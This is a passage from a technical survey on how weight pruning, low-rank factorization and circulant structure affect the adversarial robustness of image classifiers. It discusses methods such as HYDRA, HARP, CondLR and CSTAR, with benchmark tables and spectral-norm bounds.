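Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the results. The size-1 MNIST network had 91.4% to 93.1% accuracy under attacks transferred from unpruned networks, compared with 89.4% under attacks computed from its own gradients. If its gradients had been uninformative, the transferred attacks would probably have lowered its accuracy more than the direct ones.

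### Learning which weights to keep

The ADMM method still removes whatever is smallest at the end. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the adversarial loss choose the weights directly. Starting from an adversarially trained network with weights $\theta$, they look for a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that solves

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m,$$

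where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Trying every mask is impossible, so each weight gets an adjustable importance score. The network computes its outputs using only the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and the weights themselves stay fixed.

A small change in a weight's score usually doesn't change the mask, so the true gradient is zero. HYDRA instead computes the gradient as if each mask entry changed with its score. This gradient shows whether keeping a weight would lower the adversarial loss, even if that weight is currently pruned, so pruned weights can return. HYDRA fixes the mask after 20 epochs, then adjusts the remaining weights with ordinary adversarial training for another 100.

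Each score starts in proportion to its weight, and this matters a lot. With random starting scores, HYDRA was no better than removing the smallest weights at 90% sparsity. These are the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network has 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy:

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
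| Smallest weights removed | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

At 90% pruning, the three methods differ by four points of robust accuracy, but at 99% HYDRA leads training from scratch by 17 points. HYDRA also beat ADMM pruning by 3.8 points at 99% when both started from the same network. On MobileNet-v2, an already compact architecture, ADMM pruning at 99% resulted in 10% accuracy, both clean and robust, while HYDRA reached 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust accuracy.

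These figures come from PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger attacks. They also pruned networks trained for provable robustness, where no better attack can lower the result. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, a small convolutional network gave provably correct answers for 42.0% of CIFAR-10 images before pruning, 42.9% with 90% of its weights removed, 40.0% with 95% removed and 29.5% with 99% removed.

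On harder tasks, networks can be pruned less before they lose robustness. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%. Removing whole filters instead of single weights also reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, removing half of VGG-16's filters lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with a method that removes the smallest filters.

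Sehwag and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 that had been trained without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 95.0% and its robust accuracy was 0%. They used the adversarial loss to choose which half of its weights to keep, deleted the others and changed nothing else, and robust accuracy rose to 43.5%. Choosing among millions of weights is a form of training, so this doesn't mean that sparsity itself made the network robust. Keeping the same number of weights at random would be very unlikely to work.

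Developers can also compress an ordinary network first and add robustness later. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, found that adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved the robustness of networks they had already compressed. Given the results for the smallest MNIST networks, this approach probably works only if the compressed network still has spare capacity.

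### The same tests for every method

By 2025, Piras and colleagues had reviewed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and identified 26 methods for producing pruned, robust networks. Fifteen prune after training, six look for a sparse network before the main training run, and five prune during it. Only nine of the 26 had been tested against AutoAttack, although some of the papers predate it. Piras and colleagues trained 168 networks with the methods whose code they could get to work and ran AutoAttack on each at the 8/255 budget.

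This table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after pruning individual weights. HARP extends HYDRA's approach by also learning how many weights each layer should keep. LAMP sets those numbers with a formula that takes little compute, then removes the smallest weights.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, same share in every layer | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
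| Smallest weights, shares set by LAMP | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| ADMM pruning | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| FlyingBird | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |

Much of the elaborate methods' advantage over simple pruning comes from dividing the weights well among the layers. At 99% sparsity, LAMP alone recovers seven of the 15.5 points between the simplest method and HARP. It also beats five of the ten elaborate methods that Piras and colleagues tested on ResNet-18 at that sparsity. HYDRA beats LAMP by only one to three points, and ADMM pruning has practically no lead over it at 99%. The papers that introduced the elaborate methods rarely included such a simple baseline.

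Still, HARP's result at 99% sparsity is impressive. Pruning lowered robust accuracy by four points, from 49.5% in the dense network, and raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 83.1%. About 110,000 of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights remain. The pruned network is slightly more robust than the 46-million-parameter network of Mądry and colleagues on RobustBench, although the larger network has higher clean accuracy.

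FlyingBird, the other strong method, comes from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022). It moves connections during a single run of adversarial training, much as RigL does in ordinary training, so it doesn't need a fully trained dense network. Dense networks overfit badly in adversarial training, with far higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* reports that sparsity narrows this gap, which may be why pruned networks lose so little robust accuracy.

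Published robustness figures were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points higher than those Piras and colleagues measured. The largest drop was for TwinRep, from 49.3% to 42.9% on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, and FlyingBird fell from 51.0% to 46.5%. They attribute the difference to the use of PGD, a weak attack, for the published figures. But they compared networks they had trained themselves with numbers from the original papers, and the sparsities didn't always match, so part of the gap may come from differences in training. For two methods, they couldn't reproduce the original results on CIFAR-10 and were about 5 and 15 points short.

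TwinRep represents each weight as the product of two trained numbers, which has an effect similar to weight decay, and multiplies them out at the end. With 90% of the filter parameters removed, ResNet-18 kept 44.3% robust accuracy, compared with 42.9% when TwinRep removed single weights. Every other method tested both ways did worse at that sparsity when it removed filters than when it removed single weights.

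The ranking also depends on the attack budget. Piras and colleagues ran HO-FMN, an attack that tunes its settings for each network. It searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. Of the top three methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird led mostly in a narrow range around the usual budget of 8/255.

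Newer refinements add little compared with the training recipe. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) slightly perturbs the importance scores during the search so that the chosen mask doesn't depend on tiny differences between them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of HARP and HYDRA under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 1.3 points, but HYDRA's results on ResNet-18 varied by about as much from run to run. In the same experiments, HARP without S2AP reached 49.5% on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 42.2% at 99%, whereas the benchmark reports 45.4% and 45.5%. HARP's almost flat curve in the benchmark may therefore not hold in general.

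Two other experiments suggest that robustness depends on how a network reaches its final size as well as on the size itself. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) reports that a large network that inherits weights from a pruned one becomes more robust than the same network trained from scratch. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a narrow ResNet and adds channels during adversarial training, mostly to the blocks that seem short of capacity. The grown network had 21% fewer parameters than a fixed-size ResNet-18 and used about the same computation, but its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 56.9%, compared with 51.7%. A version that grew into exactly the standard ResNet-18 reached 56.5%, so the final shape explains little of the gain. However, both grown networks also used a technique that smooths the loss around the current weights. The fixed-size network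 had plain adversarial training without it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of smoothing from that of growth.

### Faulty weights and natural variations

A hardware fault that fixes a weight at zero does the same thing as pruning, except that the weight is random and the network isn't retrained afterward. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, compared the two on a small convolutional network for MNIST, using PGD with a budget of 0.3 and averaging five runs. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights and retraining lowered robust accuracy only from 91.2% to 89.6%. Setting a random 40% of the weights to zero in the unpruned network lowered it to 60.5%.

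Pruning did not consistently make networks more sensitive to faults. With 40% of the remaining weights faulty, robust accuracy was 81.1% for the network pruned by 40% and 54.8% for the one pruned by 80%. The standard deviation reached 30 points in some cases, so five runs are too few to rank the networks. Adversarial training had a clearer effect, as clean accuracy started falling at lower fault rates than in an ordinary network.

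Robustness can also mean coping with ordinary changes in lighting, weather or facial expression, and pruning for that purpose needs different training. He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, propose a method called C-SAM. It builds on sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. C-SAM disturbs the pruning mask instead. During the search, every mask entry is a number between 0 and 1 with random noise added, and the loss penalizes these things:

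- different predictions for the same image under two noisy masks;
- a large change in prediction when the image changes naturally, relative to the margin between the top two classes;
- disagreement between the noisy mask and the final mask of zeros and ones.

A generative model supplies the altered images, for example by making a face smile more. He and Chen count an image as certified if a random variation of this kind leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least 99.9%, estimated from samples. This is a much weaker guarantee than a certified radius, which covers every change within a given distance. An attacker can search for the one variation in a thousand that causes an error, or change the pixels in ways the generative model never would.

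On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, a ResNet-18 with half its weights removed by C-SAM had 74% certified accuracy, whether it trained with 1,000 or 4,000 altered images. The unpruned network had 66% with 1,000 and 71% with 4,000. The certificates cover only 100 test images, so a difference of three points means little. The largest improvement that He and Chen report is 42 points, on GoogLeNet, where pruning with C-SAM gave 49% certified accuracy and removing the smallest weights gave 7%. But removing the smallest weights also reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67.2% to 44.1%.

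Networks trained against pixel attacks did badly on this test. With half the weights removed and 4,000 altered images in the training data, HYDRA had 48% certified accuracy on the faces and an extended version of FlyingBird had 5%. Even the unpruned adversarially trained network had only 14%. He and Chen didn't report how C-SAM's networks perform against PGD or AutoAttack, so their results don't measure worst-case robustness.

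## Why can low-rank or concentrated weights make a network easier to fool?

A network can become easier to fool without losing a single parameter, if its layers concentrate their effect on a few directions. Compare three 4-by-4 weight matrices with the same Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and also of the squared singular values:

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Largest stretch in $\ell_2$ | Largest stretch in $\ell_\infty$ |
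|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every entry ½ | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One row of ones, zeros elsewhere | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Random noise affects all three matrices about equally. A random input change of length 1 produces an output change with an average squared length of 1, because that average is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. But an attacker can choose a change along (1, 1, 1, 1), which the second and third matrices double in length. If the attacker may change every input by 0.1, one output of the third matrix can move by 0.4, while no output of the identity matrix can move by more than 0.1.

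The difference in spectral norm between low-rank and evenly spread matrices grows with width. At width 1,024 and a Frobenius norm of 32, the spectral norm is 1 if all singular values are equal, as they are for the circulant matrix that shifts its input by one place. It is 5.7 if only 32 singular values are nonzero and those are equal, and 32 if only one is nonzero. A low-rank layer therefore has a larger spectral norm than a layer with equal singular values, unless its weights are also smaller overall.

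The condition number doesn't capture this because it ignores singular values of zero. It is 1 for all three matrices in the table, regardless of how many directions each one keeps.

### Measuring concentration

Barsbey and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of compressibility. For a vector $\theta$, let $\theta_k$ keep the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. The vector is $(q, k, \epsilon)$-compressible if

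$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \epsilon,$$

where $q = 1$ measures size by the sum of absolute values and $q = 2$ by Euclidean length. A second number, the spread $\beta$, compares the entries that remain: the $k$-th largest is $1-\beta$ times the largest. For example, the two largest entries of (10, 2, 1, 1) and of (6, 6, 1, 1) make up 12 of a total of 14, so both vectors have $\epsilon = 1/7$ for $q = 1$ and $k = 2$. But the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second a spread of 0.

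A layer has spectral compressibility when its singular values meet this definition, which means that a low-rank matrix approximates the layer well. It has neuron compressibility when the sums of absolute weights in each row meet the definition, which means that a few neurons dominate and the others are easy to prune.

The bound for spectral compressibility takes three steps. Let $h$ be the layer's width and $\epsilon$ the exact share of the singular values' sum that lies outside the top $k$. The top $k$ then add up to $1-\epsilon$ of the sum, and each is at least $1-\beta$ times the largest. The whole sum is at most $\sqrt{h}$ times the Frobenius norm. Together these give

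$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F,$$

with the spectral norm on the left and the Frobenius norm on the right. The bound rises when fewer singular values dominate ($k$ falls), when they dominate more completely ($\epsilon$ falls), or when they are less equal ($\beta$ rises).

For neuron compressibility, the corresponding bound limits the largest stretch in $\ell_\infty$:

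$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\epsilon_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

Here $k$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ describe how much a few rows dominate the matrix, while $k_r$ and $\epsilon_r$ describe how much a few weights dominate within each row. Having few important rows, or neurons, raises the bound, but having few important weights within each row lowers it. This fits the linear classifier in the previous section, where removing individual weights helped against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not against $\ell_2$ attacks. In the experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, a penalty that encouraged sparsity in individual weights offset the harm from neuron compressibility under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but not the harm from spectral compressibility.

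To cover a whole network, they multiply the bounds of its layers, together with alignment factors of at most 1. The factors are needed because one layer may ignore the direction that the previous one stretches most. For a two-class network with logistic loss, the average loss under attack, $F^{\mathrm{adv}}$, then satisfies

$$F^{\mathrm{adv}} \le F + \delta\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|.$$

An attack with budget $\delta$ moves the last hidden layer by at most $\delta\hat{L}$, where $\hat{L}$ is the bound for the hidden layers. The output weights $C$ turn this into a change of at most $\delta\hat{L}\|C\|$ in the score. The logistic loss never grows faster than the score, so if the average loss without an attack is $F$, the average loss under attack is at most $F + \delta\hat{L}\|C\|$.

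A rising upper bound doesn't prove that a network becomes more vulnerable, since the true value may be far below the bound. The spectral bound is exact for the identity matrix, where it equals 1, but for the matrix with every entry ½ it is 4, twice the true value. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, and it is the better bound whenever a few equal singular values dominate and $k$ is less than $\sqrt{h}$. The spectral bound is therefore least useful for the most compressible layers.

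Barsbey and colleagues also proved lower bounds. The one for the spectral norm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \le \|W\|_2.$$

The bound is exact for the first two matrices in the table. At width 1,024 it applies only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/32, so a layer must be very close to low rank. If 32 singular values make up 99% of the total and the Frobenius norm is 32, the spectral norm is at least 5.4. Concentration does create a sensitive direction in such a layer. But these lower bounds cover one layer at a time, and later layers may cancel the effect. Only experiments can show what happens in a whole network.

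One experiment compared the bound with measured losses for networks that had two hidden layers of 300 units, with various ranks, and classified digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the extra loss under attack was 0.947. The alignment between layers showed no consistent trend as the networks became more compressible, so in this case it didn't cancel the rise in the layers' norms.

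### What happens in trained networks

Barsbey and colleagues varied concentration without changing the number of parameters, mostly by adding penalties during training. One penalty shrinks the sum of the singular values, and another pushes whole rows or filters towards zero. Because these penalties also shrink the weights overall, in the simplest experiments they reset every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after each update.

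In a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, accuracy under attack on MNIST fell steeply as the singular values became more concentrated. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary version spread over the 20 leading singular directions, while attacks on the concentrated version used only a few, as the theory predicts. For one image, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack with access only to the network's output scores also found the sensitive directions, but it needed about 200 steps.

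The same decline appeared in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The penalty on filters first made the two residual networks slightly more robust, then less robust. ResNet-18 also showed the decline under four other attacks, including AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

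For transformers, they fine-tuned pretrained models with increasing penalties on the rows. One was a standard vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, and the other was a Swin transformer, which limits most exchanges to nearby image patches, on SVHN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Strength of the penalty | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 / 38.3 | 88.9 / 38.4 |
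| 0.005 | 92.1 / 36.9 | 88.7 / 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 / 21.9 | 88.0 / 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 / 12.3 | 88.1 / 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 / 11.1 | 87.5 / 8.3 |

The Swin results are more convincing than the ViT results because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while robust accuracy fell by 30. The ViT's loss may come partly from the network being worse overall. Both tests used an attack budget of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255, because a network without adversarial training has almost no robustness left at the larger budget. The figures show how quickly such a network loses the little robustness it has.

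CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on captioned photographs with stronger row penalties, it was less robust at classifying ImageNet pictures, even though it hadn't trained on the ImageNet labels for that test. The weakness of concentrated features also transferred to a new task. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had its hidden layers frozen and a new output layer trained for CIFAR-10, more compressible versions of the network were less robust.

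Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but greater compressibility still lowered it, even at the full budget of 8/255. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial, so these experiments don't show whether training entirely on adversarial images would reduce the effect.

Universal adversarial examples, which use a single change to fool a network on many different images, help separate the effect of concentrated weights from that of large weights. Scaling up the weights made fully connected networks easier to fool with changes designed for each image, but not with universal ones. Concentrating the weights made them vulnerable to both. This would be expected if concentration creates directions in which the network is sensitive for nearly every image. Conversely, training ResNet-18 against universal changes reduced the spread $\beta$ among its dominant filters.

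Most of these networks were compressible but not yet compressed. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 models, the ordinary model quickly lost clean and robust accuracy, while the compressible one kept much more of both. But no pruned version of the compressible model did better than the unpruned ordinary model. Concentration therefore hurts a network that will stay at full size but helps one that will lose many filters. Even with adversarial fine-tuning after pruning, robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy as more filters were removed.

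Pruning caused less loss when it removed about the same share $\epsilon$ of the filters' total size from each layer, instead of the same share of filters. It also caused less loss when training penalized differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, so that no single filter dominated. A separate penalty on the alignment between successive layers helped too. HARP, one of the strongest methods in the adversarial pruning benchmark, produced smaller $\ell_\infty$ norms than a simpler pruning method, although it wasn't designed to.

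Compression can still improve robustness if it also makes the weights smaller. An ordinary penalty on filters both shrinks all the weights and concentrates them. ResNet-18 became slightly more robust with a weak penalty of this kind, but less robust with stronger ones. A compact network's robustness therefore depends on the balance between the two effects, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed.

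### Keeping the singular values in a narrow band

Low-rank layers can develop uneven singular values during training, even among the directions they keep. In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) tracked the condition numbers of LeNet5 on MNIST. These grew moderately in the full network but very steeply under three low-rank training methods that removed 80% of the parameters. The researchers suggest that the singular values grow to make up for the missing parameters.

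Their method, CondLR, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = USV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ each have $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is a small $r$-by-$r$ matrix. The nonzero singular values of $W$ are then those of $S$, which are cheap to compute. Each training step updates the three factors separately, makes the columns of $U$ and $V$ perpendicular again, and moves any singular value of $S$ outside the band $[s-\varepsilon,\ s+\varepsilon]$ to the nearest edge. The centre $s$ is the root mean square of the singular values. Setting $\varepsilon = \tau s/(2+\tau)$ keeps the condition number at or below $1+\tau$. With $s = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the band runs from 1.905 to 2.095.

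In the argument for this method, Savostianova and colleagues bound the ratio of the percentage change in a network's output to the percentage change in its input. The bound is the product of the layers' condition numbers and a constant for the activations. This bound can fail for low-rank matrices. The matrix with every entry ½ has a condition number of 1, so the ratio should never exceed 1. For the input (1.1, −0.9, 1, −1), every output is 0.1. Adding 0.05 to each input changes the input by about 5% of its length but doubles the output, so the ratio is about 20. The bound fails here because the matrix discards most of the input, leaving an output so small that a small change can double it.

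The band may still help simply because, among matrices with a given rank and Frobenius norm, those with equal singular values have the smallest spectral norm. But the band moves with $s$, so it doesn't stop all the singular values from growing together.

These are results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, under a one-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.006, about a fifth of the usual one:

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
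|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Two-factor low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, $\tau = 0$ | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR, $\tau = 0.1$ | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR, $\tau = 0.5$ | 50% | 90.0% | 48.8% |
| Two-factor low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, $\tau = 0$ | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, $\tau = 0.1$ | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

CondLR was more robust than simple low-rank training at both sizes, and at 50% it could beat the ordinary network. But the evenness of the singular values can't fully explain robustness, which didn't closely follow the condition number. At 50%, perfectly equal singular values gave the lowest accuracy under attack of the three CondLR settings, though at 80% they did better than $\tau = 0.1$. An uncompressed network trained to keep all its singular values equal reached only 41.2% under attack.

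### Penalizing uneven singular values

A fixed rank and a hard band can restrict training too much. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the band with a penalty and let the rank of each layer change. They use the same factors $U$, $S$ and $V$, and the penalty is

$$R(S) = \left\|S^\top S - \alpha^2 I\right\|_F, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}.$$

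$R(S)$ equals $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the squared singular values, so it is zero when they are all equal. For singular values 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, their mean is 5, and $R = \sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} = 5.66$. The gradient has a simple form,

$$\nabla R(S) = \frac{2S\,(S^\top S - \alpha^2 I)}{R(S)},$$

which here is 4.24 for the larger singular value and −1.41 for the smaller. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes them to 2.58 and 1.14, so the condition number falls from 3 to about 2.3.

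Schotthöfer and colleagues also proved that the condition number $\kappa(S)$ is at most $\exp\left(R(S)/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r^2)\right)$, where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value of $S$. For singular values of 3 and 1, the bound is 55, far above the true condition number of 3, but for 1.1 and 1 it is 1.11, very close to the true 1.1.

The penalty evens out the singular values, but it also shrinks the weights. The same gradient step reduced the Frobenius norm from 3.16 to 2.82, and multiplying all the singular values by 10 would multiply $R$ by 100. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from smaller weights.

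One round of training, which they call RobustDLRT, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to $U$ and $V$. Add them to $U$ and $V$ as new columns and make all the columns perpendicular, which doubles the available rank to $2r$.
2. Rewrite $S$ as a $2r$-by-$2r$ matrix in these new directions, without changing $W$.
3. Keep $U$ and $V$ fixed and train $S$ for ten steps on the loss plus $\beta R(S)$, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty.
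4. Compute the singular values of $S$ and drop the smallest ones, as long as their combined size stays below 5 to 10% of the Frobenius norm. Reduce $U$ and $V$ to match.

Each layer can thus gain or lose directions as needed. The program never has to build the full matrix. The columns must stay perpendicular so that the singular values of $S$ remain those of $W$. A LoRA-style version without this condition was six points less accurate on clean aerial photographs and five points less accurate under attack.

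One layer of a VGG16 trained on these photographs shows the problem the penalty is meant to fix. With ordinary training, the layer's singular values ranged from 1.86 down to 0.94, a condition number of 1.97. After low-rank training without the penalty, they ranged from 2.78 down to 0.82, a condition number of 3.38. Under a one-step attack of strength 0.3, accuracy was 55.0% for the ordinary network and 43.4% for the low-rank one. However, the layer's largest singular value (its spectral norm) had also risen by about half, which could explain the difference in accuracy just as well as the higher condition number.

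The main results are averages over ten runs, except in the last row, which averages five or ten:

| VGG16 on aerial photographs | Parameters removed | Clean | Attack strength 0.1 | Attack strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.4% | 76.4% | 55.0% |
| Low-rank | 95.3% | 93.9% | 72.4% | 43.4% |
| Low-rank with penalty | 95.8% | 94.6% | 78.7% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary with penalty | none | 92.5% | 86.3% | 68.0% |

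The penalty helps both networks, but the low-rank one remains easier to fool. The penalty raised the low-rank network's accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7% under the weaker attack and recovered most of the loss under the stronger one. With a penalty of the same kind, the full-size network (last row) was 7.6 points more accurate than the low-rank one at strength 0.1 and 14.7 points more accurate at 0.3, though it lost about two points of clean accuracy.

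Recovery also varied between architectures. On the same photographs, low-rank training reduced a vision transformer's accuracy at strength 0.1 from 92.2% to 82.1%, and the penalty raised it only to 85.7%. On CIFAR-10, the penalized transformer reached 69.3%, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary one, but it had kept a quarter of its parameters.

All the CondLR results and the main RobustDLRT results come from one-step attacks on networks without adversarial training. The attack in the aerial-photograph table is especially mild because it changes the pixel value with the largest gradient by the full amount and the others proportionally less. Schotthöfer and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that worked best against each attack.

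They ran two attacks with five steps each. Under one of these, Mixup, the penalized VGG16 classified 84.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at strength 0.1 and 81.3% at strength 0.75. Yet the one-step attack had reduced its accuracy to 32.8% at strength 0.3. Accuracy under Mixup barely fell despite the much larger budget, which is a sign of gradient masking. These results support the link between singular values and sensitivity to simple attacks, but PGD or AutoAttack could give much lower accuracy.

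### Low-rank layers with adversarial training

An earlier method, *CSTAR* (Phan, Yin and colleagues, 2023), also combined low-rank layers with adversarial training and was better tested. It stores each convolutional layer as a small core and two thin matrices. It works much like the ADMM pruning of Ye and colleagues, but with a low-rank copy of the weights instead of a sparse one. To choose the ranks, CSTAR sorts the singular values of all layers together and keeps the largest ones that fit the parameter budget. It then fine-tunes the small factors on PGD examples.

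In the table, the uncompressed ResNet-18 had 83.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.8% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Size reduction | CSTAR | Column pruning by the method of Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 82.3 / 48.8 | 76.9 / 45.6 |
| 16 times | 80.9 / 47.4 | 70.2 / 41.8 |
| 64 times | 72.1 / 44.4 | 52.0 / 32.5 |

With CSTAR, an eightfold reduction lowered robust accuracy by only one point, about as much as it lowered clean accuracy. CSTAR doesn't penalize uneven singular values, so low rank needn't greatly reduce robust accuracy when the adversarial loss guides the compression. That loss penalizes any direction that an attack can use, which may keep the largest singular values down or make later layers insensitive to the corresponding directions.

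ImageNet was much harder. ResNet-18 had 26.6% robust accuracy at full size, 25.8% at half size, 14.8% at an eighth and 9.3% at a sixteenth. Clean accuracy fell from 50.8% to 17.9%, so the smallest networks seem to have lacked capacity for the task. An uneven spread of singular values would not explain such a large drop in clean accuracy.

### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Uneven singular values may also explain why pruned networks suddenly lose robustness at very high sparsity. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that removing some weights lowers a network's Lipschitz constant, but removing too many leaves rows or columns empty and makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned. They treat a matrix's condition number as infinite if any singular value is zero, so every low-rank matrix is ill-conditioned by their definition.

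A 2022 method by Wei, Xu and colleagues combined tensor products with differentiable constraints for sparsity and robustness. In a tensor product of two small matrices, also called a Kronecker product, each singular value is the product of one singular value from each small matrix. Two small matrices with condition numbers of 2 and 3 therefore give a large matrix with a condition number of 6, so a designer can control the large matrix's condition number through the small ones.

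The theory that Feng and colleagues offer for sparse networks is weak. Their main inequality is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

where $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. They conclude that sparsity, by shrinking $\|W\|$, forces the condition number up. But for a single linear layer, $L$ is at most $2\|W\|$, so the left side never exceeds 1, and every condition number is at least 1. The inequality is true without telling us anything about sparsity.

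The penalty added during adversarial training is the sum over layers of $\log(10^{-4} + \|W_l\|_F^2)$. It makes the weights smaller, but it doesn't contain the condition number either. Dividing all the weights by ten would reduce the penalty but leave the condition numbers unchanged. The measured condition numbers were lower in networks trained this way, though the formula doesn't guarantee that.

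The penalty nevertheless worked well in experiments that included AutoAttack. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 49.9% to 54.1% with 90% of the weights removed, and from 45.6% to 53.5% with 95% removed. HYDRA reached 49.2% and 47.5% in the same comparison. The larger gain at 95% fits the idea that extremely sparse networks need more control over their weights, but smaller weights could also explain the gain, even if conditioning did not change.

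The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is less clear. Feng and colleagues report that robust accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% in the dense wide residual network to 72.76% with 90% of the weights removed, but their main results list 57.63% for the same architecture, dataset, sparsity and type of attack. Unless the two tests used different settings, at least one figure is wrong.

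## Does circulant structure make a network's sensitivity easier to bound?

For a circulant layer, a single Fourier transform gives the exact spectral norm. The matrix multiplies each wave $k$ in its input by the factor $\hat c_k$. With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves lengths, so only this multiplication can stretch anything. The singular values are therefore the magnitudes $|\hat c_k|$, and

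$$\|\mathrm{circ}(c)\|_2 = \max_k |\hat c_k|.$$

For example, $\mathrm{circ}(1, 2, 0, 0)$ has the Fourier factors $3$, $1-2i$, $-1$ and $1+2i$. Its singular values are 3, √5, 1 and √5, so its spectral norm and condition number are both 3. At width 1,024, finding the singular values this way takes about 10,000 steps, compared with on the order of a billion for a dense matrix.

Diagonal factors and zero padding make the calculation less exact. A network whose norms are easy to compute also may not be any harder to fool.

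### Few parameters without concentrated singular values

These two circulant matrices each store four numbers and have the same Frobenius norm:

| First column | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Spectral norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, ignoring the zeros |

The first matrix shifts its input by one place and loses no information, while the second has rank 1 and keeps only the average of the inputs. A matrix with few parameters therefore needn't have concentrated singular values, which made networks easier to fool in the previous section. A rank-1 matrix of width 1,024 stores 2,048 numbers and has one nonzero singular value. A circulant matrix of that width stores half as many numbers but can have 1,024 nonzero singular values. These singular values can be any size, except that most come in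 equal pairs when the entries of $c$ are real.

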